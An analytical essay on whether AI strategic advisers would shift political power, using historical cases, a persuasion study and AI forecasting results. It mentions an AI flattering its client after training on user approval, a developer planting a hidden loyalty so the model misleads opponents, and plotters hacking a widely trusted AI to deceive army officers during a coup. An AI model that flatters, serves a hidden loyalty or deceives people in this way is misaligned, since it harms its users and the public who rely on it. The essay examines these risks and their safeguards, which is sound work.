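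The evidence that the quality of thought made the difference is weaker. Wei and Chu had much the same ideas as Shang Yang's Qin but didn't keep enforcing them. Köprülü lasted longer than the ten viziers before him mainly because the sultan backed him. In Russia in 1999, the government's television channels probably mattered more than anyone's script. In 1965, President Johnson bombed North Vietnam although his government's war games had correctly forecast that bombing wouldn't work. The best counterexamples are the Prussian general staff, which won with a better rifle and then with a worse one, and Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases. Both served clients who already had large forces, so good thinking multiplied their existing power.

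Good strategic thinking seems to have been scarcer for some tasks than others. Political practitioners barely beat chance at choosing messages, so hardly anyone seems to have had that skill. For other tasks, rulers could often find a substitute for any one adviser. Duke Xiao was already looking for a reformer when Shang Yang arrived, and Prussia trained dozens of planners.

Rulers struggled to find advisers who were both able and loyal. Egorov and Sonin's model of viziers and Jost's research on security councils both suggest that rulers often turned down better advice because they feared the people who would give it. An able adviser with no ambitions of its own would remove that fear, which is probably the best reason in the human record to worry about AI counsel. The usual reason given is instead that strategic geniuses are rare.

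The record gives the least support to the premise that opponents will lack equal access to strategic advice. Other powers had copied Prussia's general staff by 1914, Yushchenko had employed Russian political technologists before he ran against them, and Tymoshenko had American consultants when she faced Manafort's client. Lasting one-sided advantages mostly came from owning assets such as television stations, and Orbán lost in 2026 despite that kind of advantage. But AI differs from these precedents because a developer can keep a model to itself, while a human adviser can change sides or train the other side's staff.

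### How an AI adviser would differ from a human one

A ruler with many copies of an AI adviser could have some draft a plan and others attack it from the viewpoint of each minister, general and neighbouring state. This would be more like having a general staff than a single adviser such as Richelieu. But copies of one model probably share its blind spots. Kautilya told kings to believe a report when three spies who didn't know one another agreed on it. By that standard, agreement among copies may be no better evidence than the opinion of one.

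Speed would matter most in a crisis, such as the first hours of a coup, and less while the client waits for a harvest or an election.

AI also makes it cheap to write messages to test. If the effectiveness of advertisements follows a bell curve, as is usually assumed, the best of five is typically 1.16 standard deviations better than average, and the best of a hundred is about 2.5. With perfect tests, then, writing twenty times as many advertisements roughly doubles the advantage. But the campaign still has to pay real people to judge them all, and spreading a fixed budget over more advertisements would make each test less reliable.

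If developers align the model to its client, it has no ambitions that compete with the client's. Jones's experts in the Gulf stopped telling rulers the truth because they feared dismissal, which the model needn't fear. It could still flatter the client if its developer trained it partly on whether users liked its answers. The client would also have to be wary of the developer. Forethought warns that a developer could build a model with a hidden loyalty to someone else, which might give the developer's opponents misleading advice.

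An AI adviser would make a coup easier to keep secret, because the plotter would need fewer confidants than Simon Mann did in Equatorial Guinea. He would still have to approach soldiers, though, and the AI's developer might be keeping records. Forethought recommends that companies log how people use their models and review the logs, because some preparations for a coup look like ordinary lobbying and become noticeable only across many sessions.

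AI can carry out a plan as well as propose one, for instance by writing campaign messages and talking with voters. Campaign consultants already combine advice with execution, but if AI did enough of the work, the client could do without the staff, officials and soldiers whose refusal might have stopped him.

Finally, a model can refuse to help. If a developer trained a widely used model not to assist with coups, thousands of would-be plotters could lose their adviser at once, which has no parallel among human strategists. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such refusals will hold, because whether a request is harmful depends on context the model often lacks. Their example is a persuasive email, which could be for marketing or for fraud. A request to list the judges most likely to retire could similarly come from a journalist or from a president who plans to capture the courts. Narayanan and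 Kapoor conclude that the main defences must be outside the model. Forethought acknowledges the same difficulty with context but still recommends refusals, along with monitoring. It adds that some employees of AI developers already use versions with few safeguards, so refusal is weakest against a developer's own executives, who are among those Forethought fears most.

### AI against champion debaters

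The best evidence on AI persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

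The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. None of 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect larger than the AI average. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations, but they still trailed it by about four points.

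AI seems to have won by writing more and replying faster. Its replies were almost instant and averaged 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive a group was. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and people mostly couldn't tell when a persuader was making things up. This supports the fear that AI could help campaigns produce persuasive messages quickly and in bulk. It is much weaker evidence that AI devises better strategies, since none of the persuaders had to decide whom to talk to or what policy to adopt.

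The effect also faded. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

If a campaign got one voter in twenty to hold such a conversation several months before an election, the average opinion across the electorate would move by 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.1 points. If the conversations all took place on the last day, it would move by about 0.6 points. These figures measure agreement with a policy, and voters who change their minds about a policy often still vote for the same party. The participants were also paid volunteers who typically chatted for 14 minutes, which few voters would do for a campaign. But people may talk to AI many times, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

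AI also beat professional fundraisers. People who had talked to it gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group, compared with about 7 pence more for those who had talked to experienced canvassers. This result doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. They had already objected to tests of this kind because people often give to charity willingly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, argues that evidence has already falsified their predictions about persuasion and forecasting, or soon will. Evidence may soon falsify the prediction about persuasion, but a decisive test would have to involve people losing something they care about.

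Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access wouldn't necessarily spread power evenly. If both sides in a contest rely on the same few models, the companies that supply them can tilt the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for. This is a gap in the argument that each side's advice will offset the other's, because a ruler's rivals used to be able to hire a strategist who was independent of the ruler's own.

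### AI in forecasting contests

Forecasting is closer to strategic counsel, because an adviser has to predict how other people will react. AI has improved at it very quickly. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters clearly beat a team of the best AI systems, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance". On 5 September AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

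If the best human forecasters are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to do roughly as well as they do. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that we should find out whether they are near that limit within a year or two, when AI either levels off near their level or far surpasses it.

Some of the parity may come from copying market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but *The copier line* found something similar in ForecastBench's market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better, after adjustment for the number of tests. A model advising plotters would have no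 price to copy, since no market covers whether a particular colonel will join a secret coup.

AI systems have apparently beaten markets elsewhere. The Hindustan Times reports that the developer of one turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. But newspapers rarely write about developers who lost money, so this example has the same selection problem as a consultant's list of victories.

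A strategist also has to make a kind of forecast that these contests don't score, comparing what will happen if the client arrests his rival with what will happen if he doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the experts still thought it was behind the best people. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Rulers who arrest their rivals may usually survive because only secure rulers dare to do it, in which case the arrest itself doesn't make them safer. The institute is studying such questions with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position and change one decision, something they can't do with a historical case such as Richelieu's France.

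The contests also have short horizons, about four months for the cup. A forecaster who works with an AI company writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that tournament wins are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests. He thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but it makes up for this by doing a week's research in half an hour.

The low price of AI forecasts may be the most important finding for the argument about power. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. One man built the bot that won the cup in under 150 hours, for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them. An opposition party could afford that as easily as a president could. This equal access may not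 last if the best systems become expensive or private. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the co-founder of one forecasting company says he is a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems.

### A prime minister's second opinion

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often used AI for a second opinion. *AI in government* (Danh, 2025) reports that he would ask what others had done and whether his government should think "the complete opposite". Other members of his cabinet also used AI. *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT* (Min, 2025) reports that Kristersson's admission caused a backlash.

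Kristersson's account doesn't show that a chatbot changed any decision, let alone that it helped him keep office. According to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*, his spokesperson said he didn't give it sensitive information. Hobbes held that good advice on foreign affairs requires access to secret papers, so by his standard the chatbot couldn't have given any. Rulers who show an AI their secrets are presumably less likely to mention it in an interview, so public examples may be a poor guide to how common or influential such advice is.

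### The same adviser for Richelieu and Olivares

Suppose that in 1630 Richelieu and Olivares each received a copy of the same AI adviser, which served its client faithfully and had only the information he gave it. In their war, most of the benefit would probably have cancelled out. France would still have had its larger population and more compact territory. Letters between Madrid and Brussels took weeks, so Olivares would often have had to wait for news, however fast his adviser worked.

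The gains might not have been equal, though, because Olivares had worse mistakes to avoid. An adviser who talked him out of stationing an army in Catalonia might have spared Spain a revolt. But the Catalans had been giving him good arguments against it for years, and he needed their money badly enough to go ahead.

Both copies might also have warned their clients that the war would bring more losses than gains. Each minister wanted peace only on terms that protected his king's reputation. Each would also have guessed that his rival was hearing the same warning, which could have encouraged both to hold out for better terms.

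The larger effect would have been inside each court. Richelieu's enemies, including the queen mother, would have had no copy. He already knew more than they did through his informers, and an adviser that could search every report for signs of a plot would have made him harder to remove. Olivares would have gained in the same way. So two countries can have equal access while access within each is very unequal, and both ministers could have become more secure at home without either gaining on the other. Louis XIII would have been wise to ask for his own copy. Forethought similarly recommends that strategic AI in modern states be available to legislatures and oversight bodies as well as the executive.

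### Yanukovych with an AI in 2004

If Viktor Yanukovych had been the only person in Ukraine with an AI adviser in the spring of 2004, he would have needed to switch about four voters in a hundred to tie that December's repeat vote, which he lost by about eight points. That isn't obviously out of reach. Cheap testing might have revealed that the anti-Western campaign was repelling more voters than it attracted, and Yanukovych did win a largely fair election six years later. But the adviser would have had to persuade President Kuchma, who wasn't its client but controlled the campaign and had already ignored capable advisers.

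After the false result of 21 November, good advice could do less for Yanukovych. Officers and officials were in Singh's coordination game, each trying to guess whether the others would desert. An adviser could have suggested whom to reassure first, but only if Yanukovych knew who was wavering, and those people had strong reason to hide it. The best advice might have been to accept a new vote, which happened anyway.

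Forethought describes a more worrying possibility, in which most of an army's officers rely on the same AI for advice. Plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Such a system might have kept Ukraine's officers united behind Yanukovych in 2004, but only if they had trusted it more than the crowds they could see.

Suppose instead that the AI advised no better than the Moscow technologists but could do the work of the people who deserted. It would have read out the news when the journalists rebelled, and controlled machines that kept moving towards Kyiv despite senior security officers' objections to a crackdown. The protesters could have stayed in the square for weeks without finding anyone in the security forces to win over. Yanukovych might then have become president in 2004 despite the same bad strategy.
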